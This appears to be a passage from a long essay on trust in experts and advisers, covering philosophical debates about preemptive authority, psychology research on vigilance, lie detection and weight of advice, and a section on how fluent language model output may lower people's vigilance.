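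The argument also does not account for evidence that the expert lacks. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, which was probably wise. But if he had read a storm warning that the instructor hadn't seen, he would have had good reason to hesitate.

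Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, try to deal with such cases by limiting the expert's authority. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and a layperson sees no comet in a clear sky, the layperson may believe her eyes, because the astronomer is no better than she is at seeing comets. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet. This consequence seems acceptable, since nobody needs an astronomer to tell them whether they can see something. The larger difficulty is that Constantin and Grundmann's reply covers only laypeople whose method is as good as the expert's. The trainee with the storm warning is a worse judge of routes than his instructor, but he still has evidence that should count.

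Usually, though, the expert has already considered what the layperson knows. Suppose a doctor has seen your rash and is 80% confident that you have measles. If you then raised your own confidence to 90% because of the rash, you would be counting it twice. Defenders of preemption treat this as a reason to set your own evidence aside. Jäger thinks it is far from clear how this argument is supposed to work, because the rash and the fact that a doctor took it as a sign of measles are different pieces of evidence. But they overlap almost entirely, and someone who weighs them properly will allow for that, so the risk of double counting doesn't show that you should set your own evidence aside.

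### Blind trust

The usual objection to preemption uses the example of a doctor who has always given good advice but now tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's opinion has replaced all her own reasons about the treatment, she seems to have no grounds for refusing. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because she is surer that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide to her health. This advice is sensible, but it lets the patient use the beliefs that the doctor's opinion was supposed to replace.

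Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, rejects Zagzebski's answer and defends a narrower form of preemption, in which an expert's judgment replaces only your reasons within the expert's field. The patient can still notice that other doctors disagree, that her doctor has made a logical mistake, or that the advice conflicts with what experts in another field say. Here she can see the problem by arithmetic alone, since 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second.

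Grundmann accepts that laypeople will sometimes have to believe things that strike them as absurd, and he gives a good example of why they should. Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone makes it 12 metres longer. The gap between the rope and the ground would be about 1.9 metres all the way round, because increasing a circle's radius by h adds 2πh to its circumference, however big the circle is. Most people expect the gap to be close to zero. Someone who rejected the correct answer because it seemed obviously false would be trusting a feeling that is unreliable in this kind of case.

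In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. A patient is rarely certain that her doctor is the better judge. Suppose she is 95% sure, the doctor's credence in some diagnosis is 0.9, and hers would be 0.3 on her own. If she would adopt the doctor's credence when the doctor is the better judge and keep her own otherwise, her credence should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.87. Her own reasons still count, as the critics of preemption say they should, but so little that an observer could easily think she had replaced them. They matter much more when the doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills, because that advice is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, as the diner's $450 was.

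*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties we could still have towards experts if preemption is false. The forecaster example suggests at least one. Someone who totally trusts the forecaster about rain and hears her say 75% can reasonably settle on 70%, but can't reasonably stay at 40%.

None of this protects people who defer to the wrong person. Total Trust assumes that the expert would act in your interest, and the track-record argument assumes that she tells you what she thinks. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey (2021) raises the worry that a person who has set her own reasons aside is badly placed to notice that an expert is exploiting her. Lackey has also argued that someone raised among white supremacists will choose white supremacists as authorities, and that preemption then leaves her no way to correct what they taught her. Jäger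 replies that such people are not authorities, since an authority must be better placed to know. He concedes that this doesn't help her find a real authority, and how a layperson can identify an expert is a separate problem.

Jäger's own objection to preemption is that people want more than accuracy from an authority. Socrates claimed to know very little, but he could help people see which of their reasons were good and how they fitted together. Teachers do the same. If a pupil gets a sum wrong, her teacher wants her to find the faulty step, and she can't do that if she has replaced her working with the fact that the teacher got a different answer.

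## How do people judge a speaker's competence and honesty?

Before deferring to an expert, a person has to decide who the expert is and whether she is saying what she thinks. People can't directly observe what someone else knows, believes or wants, so they have to infer it. Psychologists call this mindreading, or theory of mind. There are three main accounts of how people do it, and the methods they describe differ in how well they would work on a mind more capable than one's own.

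### Theory, simulation and inference

According to the theory-based account, people hold assumptions about minds, much as they do about how objects fall. They assume, for example, that people know what they have seen and do what they think will get them what they want. So if Ann wants her keys and believes they are in the drawer, people expect her to look there, even if the keys are really in her coat.

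Such assumptions also apply to someone more capable than oneself. A novice watching a chess grandmaster can be confident that he sees the whole board and wants to win. But her more specific assumptions may be wrong, because she learned them from ordinary players. If she assumes that nobody gives up a queen on purpose, she will mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder.

According to the simulation account, people use their own minds as a model of other people's. To predict where Ann will look for her keys, I imagine wanting the keys and believing they are in the drawer, see what I would decide, and assume she would do the same. I learn only what I would do in her place, so a chess novice who simulates a grandmaster will predict a novice's move. Simulation may be more useful for judging motives. Someone who has never studied medicine can still imagine why a surgeon might want to hide a mistake,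 if the two have similar temptations.

The third account treats mindreading as Bayesian inference from behavior. The observer considers goals and beliefs the other person might have, and estimates how likely the behavior would be under each. If a man walks past two open bakeries and queues at a third, he probably prefers the third, since someone with no preference would have stopped at the first. This account is compatible with the other two, because the observer could use either a theory or a simulation to estimate those likelihoods.

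A novice who can't evaluate a grandmaster's moves can still judge him by his results. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, or a guesser, who answers half of them correctly. If the adviser answers five in a row correctly, the chance that he is the expert rises to 0.9⁵/(0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵), or about 95%. The hearer needn't understand how the adviser found the answers, but she does need to be able to check them eventually. The adviser's record is a guide only to questions of the same kind. It is also weak evidence of honesty, because a swindler may give good advice for years to profit from one lie.

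### Screening the source and the content

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have a set of mental processes for checking what others tell them for error and deceit. The main reason it gives is that speakers can often gain by misleading their hearers. If hearers believed everything, communication might harm them more than it helped them, and it is hard to see how people would have come to depend on it so heavily. The paper treats error as a smaller concern than deceit, because other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are.

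Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People don't expect strangers to bump into them, but they track where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

Listeners can judge a claim by its source, asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, or by its content, asking whether it fits what they already believe. Checking the content takes little effort because understanding a remark already brings related beliefs to mind. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy's claim or your belief about Gil. You would probably ignore the claim if it came from a drunk in the street, but if Gil himself told you his age, you would probably conclude that he isn't a doctor.

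A hearer can check a claim against what she already believes without judging the speaker's competence or honesty, so she can do it even when the speaker is far cleverer than she is. But the check is only as reliable as those beliefs, as the example of the rope around the equator shows.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people first accept whatever they understand and may then reject it. Their participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star," each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had a reason to care what a Monishna is. A later experiment of the same kind used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father," and participants no longer accepted them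 automatically.

### Whom children believe

Children check what people say from a very early age. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by age two they often try to correct statements they think are false.

In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris tested whether children use a speaker's past mistakes to decide whom to believe. Three- and four-year-olds watched two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave different names for objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which person had been right or wrong tended to accept the new names from the accurate one. Children who couldn't do this showed no clear preference.

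Michaelian's *The Evolution of Testimony* describes a study in which experimenters told children aged three to five that one puppet always gave the right answer and another gave some strange ones, then let the children see this for themselves. The four- and five-year-olds tended to believe the reliable puppet, but they trusted their own observations over its answers when the two conflicted.

Children take longer to deal with dishonesty. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with puppets. Three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind puppet to that of a mean one. But when the experimenters told them a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies, three-year-olds still tended to believe him, while children of four and over inferred that the opposite of what he said was true. In the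 third study, the children heard only that a mean puppet didn't want them to find a sweet. Children began to recognise at about four that he would lie about where it was, and they got better at this over the next two years.

At about four, children also start to pass the standard test of false-belief understanding, which requires them to predict that someone will look for an object where she left it, even though it has since been moved. A simple explanation is that children can't suspect deceit until they understand that beliefs can be false. Sperber and colleagues doubt this, because non-verbal tests suggested that children expect people to act on false beliefs by their second year. Several laboratories have since failed to replicate some of the infant results, so the simple explanation may still be correct.

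Michaelian points out that in all these studies the children either heard in advance who was unreliable or saw it for themselves. The studies therefore don't show that children can recognise a liar they know nothing about. This is a fair criticism of the studies on honesty, but it matters less for competence, because people ordinarily find out that someone is incompetent by watching them make mistakes. A child who knows what a ball is can use that knowledge to decide whom to believe about an object she has never seen. Adults can test a superior in the same way, by asking some questions they already know the answers to.

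### Why did she recommend it?

Suppose someone recommends a credit card and you learn that she gets a bonus if you sign up. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal hearer should take this into account. In their model, R_L(a) is the reward that the listener gets from an action a, such as signing up, and R_S(a) is the reward that the speaker gets if the listener does it. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures the speaker's benevolence. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two rewards:

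λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a).

If λ is 1, the speaker cares only about what is good for the listener, and if it is 0, only about what is good for herself.

1. The speaker considers what a naive listener would do after each thing she might say, and tends to say whatever leads to the highest expected value of this mixture. The probability that she says u is proportional to e raised to the power of β times that value, where a higher β means that she chooses more consistently.
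2. The vigilant listener reasons backwards by Bayes' theorem. He asks how likely the speaker would be to say u if the action were good for him and if it were not, given what he believes about her reward and her benevolence.

In a simplified case, one of two cards, A and B, is worth 1 to you and the other is worth 0. At first, each is equally likely to be the better card. A naive listener would take whichever card the speaker recommends. Let β be 5, and suppose a stranger with λ = 0.2 recommends A, for which she gets a bonus worth 1 to her.

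If A is better for you, she values your choosing A at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1, and your choosing B at 0. There is about a 99% chance that she will recommend A. If B is better for you, she values your choosing A at 0.8 and your choosing B at 0.2, and there is still about a 95% chance that she will recommend A. Since she would almost certainly recommend A either way, you learn very little from her advice, and your confidence that A is better should rise only from 50% to 51%.

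| Speaker | Credence in A without a bonus | Credence in A with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 73% | 51% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 98% | 95% |

A bonus for recommending a card gives a speaker another reason to recommend it, so her recommendation is weaker evidence that she thinks the card is good. The bonus matters less if she is the listener's friend, because a friend would seldom recommend a bad card just to get the bonus.

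Oktar and colleagues gave 77 adults a story of this kind. The person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. As the model predicts, participants rated the card lower when the bonus was larger and higher when they considered the speaker more altruistic. When the speaker was a stranger, some average ratings fell below neutral, so participants apparently suspected the card was bad.

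*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments, which also included stories about buying a house and taking a prescribed drug. The first had 626 participants. Each story had 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, and the Bayesian model's average predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at between 0.94 and 0.99. For individual participants, the mean correlation was 0.60. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from her benevolence, fitted the judgments as a whole slightly better, but the Bayesian model was better at predicting how much a change in incentive would matter for different speakers.

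The second experiment, with 555 participants, was meant to distinguish the simple rule from the Bayesian model. This time the speaker's reward rose with the listener's. The credit card bonus, for example, was split equally between them. The simple rule still predicts that a larger bonus lowers trust, but the Bayesian model predicts that it raises trust. Participants' ratings rose with the bonus.

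| Story | Separate rewards: Bayesian model | Linked rewards: Bayesian model | Linked rewards: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.59 |
| House | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.21 |
| Medicine | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.49 |

The figures are correlations with average judgments. They show that people don't automatically discount advice from someone with an incentive, but they are weaker evidence for reasoning about motives than they look. If a $1,000 bonus is split equally, the person who signs up gets $500, which makes the card a better choice whatever the speaker was thinking. In the medical story, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success with patients, so a large payment was also a sign of competence. The experiments also told participants exactly what each speaker stood to gain, which people rarely know outside a laboratory. (Researchers have since given language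 models similar tasks.)

The model is encouraging for people judging someone more capable than themselves, because they need to know what the speaker wants and would gain, but not how she reached her conclusion. However, it assumes that the speaker expects the listener to be naive. A cleverer speaker may expect vigilance and, for example, mention a small commission to seem frank while hiding a large one. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites work by Fang and colleagues suggesting that listeners are not vigilant when speakers exploit their reasoning in this way.

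### Can people tell when someone is lying?

When researchers asked people in 75 countries how to tell when someone is lying, 64% said that liars look away, and fewer than 1% mentioned the speaker's motives. Elizabeth Fricker and several other philosophers also believe that insincerity tends to show in a speaker's manner. In *Deception detection research*, Graham reviews the evidence that they are wrong.

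In a typical experiment, people tell truths and lies in equal numbers, and judges try to say which are which. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis and found that judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Police officers and other professionals did no better than students. One reason is that liars show few signs of lying. Michaelian cites a review of 46 studies of eye contact. Five found that liars look away more than honest people, six found that they look away less, and 35 found no difference.

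Fricker objects to studies of lie detection on the grounds that people who lie on an experimenter's instructions feel no guilt or fear of discovery that might reveal the lie. Graham answers that some of the studies used lies told by real criminal suspects, and that judges were right about 53% of the time whether or not the speakers had a special motive to be believed.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, designed an experiment to meet this objection. Students played a trivia game for money, and when the experimenter left the room, a partner who was secretly working for her suggested looking up the answers. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those later denied it in a recorded interview. The other 96 all said they had not cheated. Other students then watched some of the recordings and correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the false ones.

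At those rates, a judge's suspicion is very weak evidence of lying. About 16% of the students who denied cheating were lying. If a judge thought one of them was lying, the chance that the student was lying would rise only to about 18%.

The judges did much better with genuine confessions, which they believed 95% of the time. They also believed most of the false ones, but Levine had to arrange those himself because nobody in the original interviews falsely confessed to cheating. A judge who believed every confession in those interviews would have made no mistakes. Believing confessions fits the kind of reasoning that Oktar and colleagues describe, since people seldom have anything to gain by a false confession.

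Levine also found that some people seem honest and others don't, whether or not they are telling the truth. People tend to believe speakers who are confident, friendly and engaged. These speakers may lie more than others because they get away with it. Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, seemed trustworthy to professional investigators as well as his clients.

People usually discover lies through something other than the liar's behavior. Hee-Sun Park and her colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie someone had told them and how they found out. The most common answers were information from other people (32%), a combination of methods (31%), physical evidence (18%) and confessions (14%). Only 2% mentioned the liar's behavior. The study covers only lies that the students discovered, so it can't show how often people get away with lying. It does suggest that listeners should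 spend less time watching how a speaker behaves and more time asking other people.

Levine's own explanation of the findings is truth-default theory. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he writes that people tend to believe others unless something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to lie. This is sensible if lies are rare. If one statement in twenty is a lie, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time, while someone who judges each statement as accurately as Levine's students judged denials will be right only about 56% of the time.

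Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. But constant, low-level vigilance that seldom stops people from accepting what they hear would look much like default trust to an observer. The two sides disagree more clearly about whether vigilance protects people much.

### Does vigilance keep speakers honest?

Michaelian thinks that testimony is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest, and that hearers' vigilance contributes only a little. Close checking takes effort and can cause offence, so people rarely do it. Dan Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because they face vigilant hearers. On this view, the rarity of lies is not evidence that vigilance has little effect, just as the rarity of fare dodging is not evidence that ticket inspectors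 have little effect.

A deterrent works only if liars have some chance of being caught, and judging people by their manner provides almost none. The chance that a lie will be discovered later might be enough. Someone who would gain $10 from a lie, but lose $100 worth of goodwill if her friends found out, is better off telling the truth whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. This supports Sperber's explanation, provided that vigilance includes checking stories afterwards and remembering who lied. The deterrent is therefore weakest for strangers, who may be gone before anyone finds out. Some people would presumably tell the truth even if nobody could catch them, so both explanations may be partly right.

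Shieber argues in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* that people are vigilant, but for signs of social status rather than truth. In one study he cites, adults and even children judged from photographs alone which political candidate looked more competent, and their judgments predicted election results with over 70% accuracy, although faces are no guide to intelligence. People are much better at judging status. Participants who saw photographs of pairs of employees judged which one had the higher rank, and their judgments correlated with actual rank at 0.6 to 0.7.

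Shieber adds that conversation is puzzling if its purpose is to exchange information. People are keener to talk than to listen, and they don't keep track of who owes whom information. Both habits make sense if people talk partly to impress one another.

His evidence shows that people are easily misled when they have only a face or a manner to go on. It doesn't show that they ignore better evidence when they have it. Four-year-olds prefer an informant who has been right before, and adults in the credit card studies changed their opinion of the same friend's advice when they learned about a $1,000 bonus. The bonus doesn't lower the friend's status, so concern with status can't easily explain the change. Sperber and colleagues conceded from the start that detecting lies from behavior is hard. They wanted more research on how people adjust their trust to the topic, the situation and the speaker's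 motives, and the later experiments on motives provide some of it.

### Fluent machines

A language model can write confidently and politely about almost anything. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that this may get past people's vigilance even if the system has no intention of deceiving anyone. He calls fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals" because they are real features of the system but don't carry the information they would in a person. As Magnus also argues, a model can acquire an expert's style without acquiring the expert's knowledge. Similarly, a person who patiently helps a stranger gives up time, but a language model gives up almost nothing by being patient and friendly.

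People have learned to discount advertising claims that take little effort to make, but Maynard thinks AI output differs in two ways. It appears to have taken effort, because it responds to the user's own question, and there is no salesman with an obvious commission. Users may also ask the system whether an argument is good or a source is reliable, leaving the checking to the system as well.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) similarly argues that training a model towards what readers prefer can make it sound confident without risking its reputation as a human speaker would. The paper is replying to the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who holds that people are generally hard to deceive.

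Maynard says that nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and the evidence he offers is indirect. Fluent statements seem truer to people, sometimes even to those who know better. One study found that human evaluators sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user to a correct one. Maynard also cites an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in which AI-generated messages changed people's attitudes, but it measured short-term changes, and the messages may have persuaded people by giving them good reasons. A survey of 666 people found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but this could equally be because people who think less critically use AI more. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites other work suggesting that fluent answers often make people less vigilant.

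A direct test of Maynard's hypothesis would vary how fluent and friendly answers are while keeping their accuracy the same. It would compare how readily people believe the answers when they think the source is a person and when they think it is an AI system. The hypothesis implies that fluency should make people more likely to believe the AI's answers, even though fluent answers are no more likely to be accurate. Maynard expects the effect to shrink if people receive a warning, know the subject well, compare several sources or see the system's errors.

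The contrast with human speakers may also be smaller than these arguments suggest. Madoff's manner didn't reveal his dishonesty either, and evidence that turns up later is usually what exposes human liars. Users can collect similar evidence about an AI system by checking some of its answers. But as Maynard notes, many AI errors may go undetected, and a user who never learns of them has no reason to become more careful.

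## How much weight do people give to others' conclusions?

Once someone has decided that an adviser is competent and honest, she still has to settle how far to move toward the adviser's answer. Psychologists usually study this with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that she crosses:

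weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a person first estimates 100, hears advice of 140 and settles on 112, the weight she gives the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 participants and found that they gave advice an average weight of 0.39. What participants heard about the adviser made the most difference. They gave a weight of 0.32 to novices and others whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 to advisers with a neutral description, and 0.48 to experts and others whose description suggested good advice. When the description was neutral, participants gave more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective questions, such as stock forecasts (0.55),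 than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no detectable difference, although very few of the studies included children or people over 65.

The true averages are probably somewhat lower. Some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished, and after correcting for this, Bailey and colleagues estimated the three averages at 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. Researchers also usually score a move away from the advice as 0 rather than as a negative weight, which raises the average. Bailey and colleagues also report that the perceived quality of advice had an independent effect, but its actual accuracy did not. The finding about accuracy is less certain, because they could establish accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of the analysis that compared predictors.

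### Averaging and choosing

Averaging two estimates helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the truth is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120, the errors are 10 and 20, but the average is 105, which is off by only 5. If the estimates are 110 and 130, the errors are 10 and 30, and the average is off by 20, which is the same error you would get on average by picking one of the two at random.

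Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people who revise an estimate after seeing someone else's tend either to average the two or to choose one of them. Which strategy is better depends on how likely they are to pick the more accurate person, how much the two people differ in accuracy, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging was the better strategy in a wide range of conditions. People still tended to choose, and most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

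Choosing one of two people's estimates seldom beats averaging them. Suppose their errors are independent and do not lean in either direction. A simple average then beats even the better person's estimate unless the other person's typical error is more than √3 (about 1.7) times as large. Someone who chooses also has to know which person is better.

Because people use different strategies, the average weight may also not describe anyone. If four judges in ten ignore the advice, four average it with their own estimate and two adopt it outright, the mean weight is 0.4, though none of the judges gave the advice that weight.

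Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight, which is right only if the adviser is as accurate as the judge. How much a judge loses by giving too little weight also depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose your typical error is 20, and again that errors are independent and lean neither way. ("Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error.)

| Weight on the adviser | Your typical error if the adviser's is 20 | Your typical error if the adviser's is 10 |
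|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.39 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

When an adviser is as accurate as you are, giving their opinion the usual weight of 0.39 is almost as good as giving it the ideal 0.5. When the adviser is twice as accurate, the ideal weight is 0.8, and staying at 0.39 makes your error more than 40% larger than it would be at the ideal weight. Simply copying the adviser's answer would be more accurate than staying at 0.39.

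### Why people favor their own estimates

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* sets out two common explanations for why people give advice less weight than their own estimates. One is anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust it too little. The other is access to reasons, since a person knows why she said 100 but sees only that the adviser said 140. Some psychologists add that people overrate themselves.

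People may discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. This would explain why they take more advice when they know little about a subject, since they then have few reasons of their own, but nearly any account would predict that. If missing reasons were the only cause, people should follow advice more when it comes with reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification (2025)* indicates that advice can influence people just as much without reasons.

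A better test is to have people combine two opinions when neither is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged the estimates of two other people, even though they received the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. The paper concludes that neither people's access to their own reasons nor an inflated view of themselves adequately explains the difference.

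People seem to make poorer use of others' estimates partly because they already have an opinion. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Participants in a "blindfold" condition, who could not form their own opinion first, used the estimates more evenly and were more accurate than those who could. Anchoring would explain this, but probably not fully. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that the bias toward prior beliefs is consistent only in research on advice. When people revise probabilities on other kinds of evidence, they sometimes cling to their prior beliefs and sometimes neglect them. If anchoring were the full explanation, the bias should be just as consistent there.

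*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people overrate themselves. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, judged which way some of them were moving, and rated their confidence. They then saw an adviser's judgment and confidence, revised their answer, and were told the correct one. The advisers were seven computer agents, most built from the participant's own earlier performance. One was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, one was 20 points less accurate, and the others were equally accurate but differed in their confidence. Participants worked with each adviser for 54 rounds.

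The 46 participants gave their advisers a weight of only 0.36, even though the advisers were on average as accurate as they were. The participants did not think they were better than their advisers, estimating their own accuracy at 55% and the advisers' at 56%, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues showed 43 people their own and the adviser's actual accuracy before each set of rounds, and the weight was 0.35.

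This is strong evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they think they are better than the adviser. They could still discount it because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's, since each participant had seen the dots herself but had only the adviser's answer and a numerical confidence rating. Zonca and colleagues found that participants used their own confidence almost ideally but made far too little use of the adviser's, perhaps because people trust their own feeling of certainty more than someone else's stated confidence.

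*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers a more charitable explanation. Outside the experiments, trusting too much can do people serious harm, so a general habit of discounting advice may serve them well. This agrees with what Sperber and colleagues say about vigilance, and it would explain why people average the opinions of two strangers but give less weight to an opinion that competes with their own. However, the advisers in the dot experiments had no motives, and participants could see after every round how good the advisers were. If discounting is a defense against deceit, people continue to do it even when there is no danger of being deceived.

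### Pairs who share their confidence

In a judge-advisor experiment, one person decides and the other never replies. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) studied pairs who had to agree. Both members saw two brief displays, one with a faint target, and each said privately which display had the target. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

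Bahrami and colleagues compared several models of what the pair might be doing. The one that fitted best assumes that the partners share only their confidence. In this model a person's confidence is the strength of what she saw divided by the amount of noise in her vision. The pair adds up the confidence for each answer and goes with the larger total. Let s₁ and s₂ stand for the partners' sensitivities, meaning how well each can detect the target. Adding the two confidences adds the useful part of each, which gives s₁ + s₂. The random parts are independent and partly cancel, so they grow only by a factor of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

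(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

If the partners are equally good, the pair's sensitivity is about 1.41 times that of either partner. But the pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker one's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the stronger one's. Below that, the stronger partner should decide alone. The next table compares three of the models, with the stronger partner's sensitivity set at 1.

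| Weaker partner | Toss a coin when they disagree | Share confidence | Share what they saw and how reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

In principle, even a very weak partner can contribute something, as the last column shows. But when one partner says "I'm fairly sure," the pair can't tell whether that person has good eyesight and saw a faint target or has poor eyesight and was misled by noise.

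Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone. Bahrami and colleagues then secretly added noise to one partner's display, and most of the pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member, as the model predicts. In another version, pairs lost the benefit when they could exchange answers but not discuss them, even though they still learned the correct answer after each round. Pairs who could talk but never learned the correct answer kept the benefit.

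That last finding means that two people can improve on their separate judgments without ever checking them. But only eleven pairs took part in that version, and the task was very simple. The partners had also spent their lives learning what it feels like to see something clearly. Two people discussing an investment may have much less idea of when their own judgment is good.

Two people may not need to talk to benefit from each other's judgment. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier research in which the two never interacted, and taking the more confident person's answer each time did better than either person alone.

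### Treating unequal partners as equals

Pairs could avoid the problem of the weak partner by giving the stronger one more say. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) tested whether they do in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, using a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China. The participants were 98 men, and each pair completed 256 rounds, according to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015). Partners weighted their opinions nearly equally however much they differed in ability, even when they received explicit feedback about the gap or could earn money by being accurate together.

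This seems to conflict with the judge-advisor experiments, in which people favor themselves. One difference is that a judge can quietly ignore an adviser, while partners who have to agree face each other and may not want to seem arrogant or useless. But in both cases, people respond too little to differences in competence. The stronger member of a pair gives way too often and the weaker one not often enough, and the judge gives an expert only slightly more weight than a novice.

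Confidence may contribute to the bias. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that partners' confidence ratings become more similar over repeated rounds. If a good observer and a poor one both end up saying "70% sure," they can no longer use confidence to tell which of them to follow.

Philosophers would say these pairs treat each other as epistemic peers despite evidence that they aren't. The equal weight view does not recommend doing this.

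People can avoid this bias. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* describes experiments in which pairs who first decided privately gave the less reliable partner too much credit. When pairs negotiated straight away, the more reliable partner dominated, as he should have, and the pair did better. Like the blindfolded calorie estimators, these people used each other's judgment better when they had not already committed themselves. However, private judgments keep two people's errors independent, so a pair that skips them loses one of the main reasons for consulting a second person.

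### When confidence misleads

Confidence is useful only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. This is different from calibration. An adviser who gets 60% of answers right and always says "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use her confidence to decide which answers to accept.

Zonca and colleagues included an adviser who was no more accurate than the participant but whose confidence tracked accuracy closely (a correlation of about 0.7, compared with about 0.23 for participants). In the first experiment, this adviser improved participants' accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for the adviser who was 20 points more accurate. When participants knew the advisers' records in advance, the improvements were 15 and 17 points. So an equally accurate adviser who knows when she is likely to be wrong can help almost as much as a more accurate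 one. But participants who had only feedback to judge by could not reliably distinguish this adviser from one whose confidence was uninformative.

People noticed an adviser's general confidence much more easily, and it influenced them more than it should have. An adviser whose average confidence was 20 points higher gained about 0.06 in weight. An adviser who was 20 points more accurate gained about the same, but an ideal reasoner would have increased that adviser's weight roughly three times as much.

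Confident advisers lose only some of their extra influence when their errors come to light. Participants learned to discount advisers who were habitually overconfident, but they made only about two-fifths of the correction an ideal reasoner would have made, even though they had seen the right answer after every round. Most everyday advice comes with far less feedback, so overconfident advisers presumably keep more of their influence there.

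Judges also have difficulty knowing how confident to be in their own answers. Participants in the first experiment were 69% confident on average and right 46% of the time. Telling participants in the second experiment their own figures narrowed the gap to 63% confidence and 47% accuracy. The most overconfident participants also made the poorest use of advice. A person who feels almost certain sees little reason to change their answer, even if they think well of the adviser.

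### Advice from people and advice from AI

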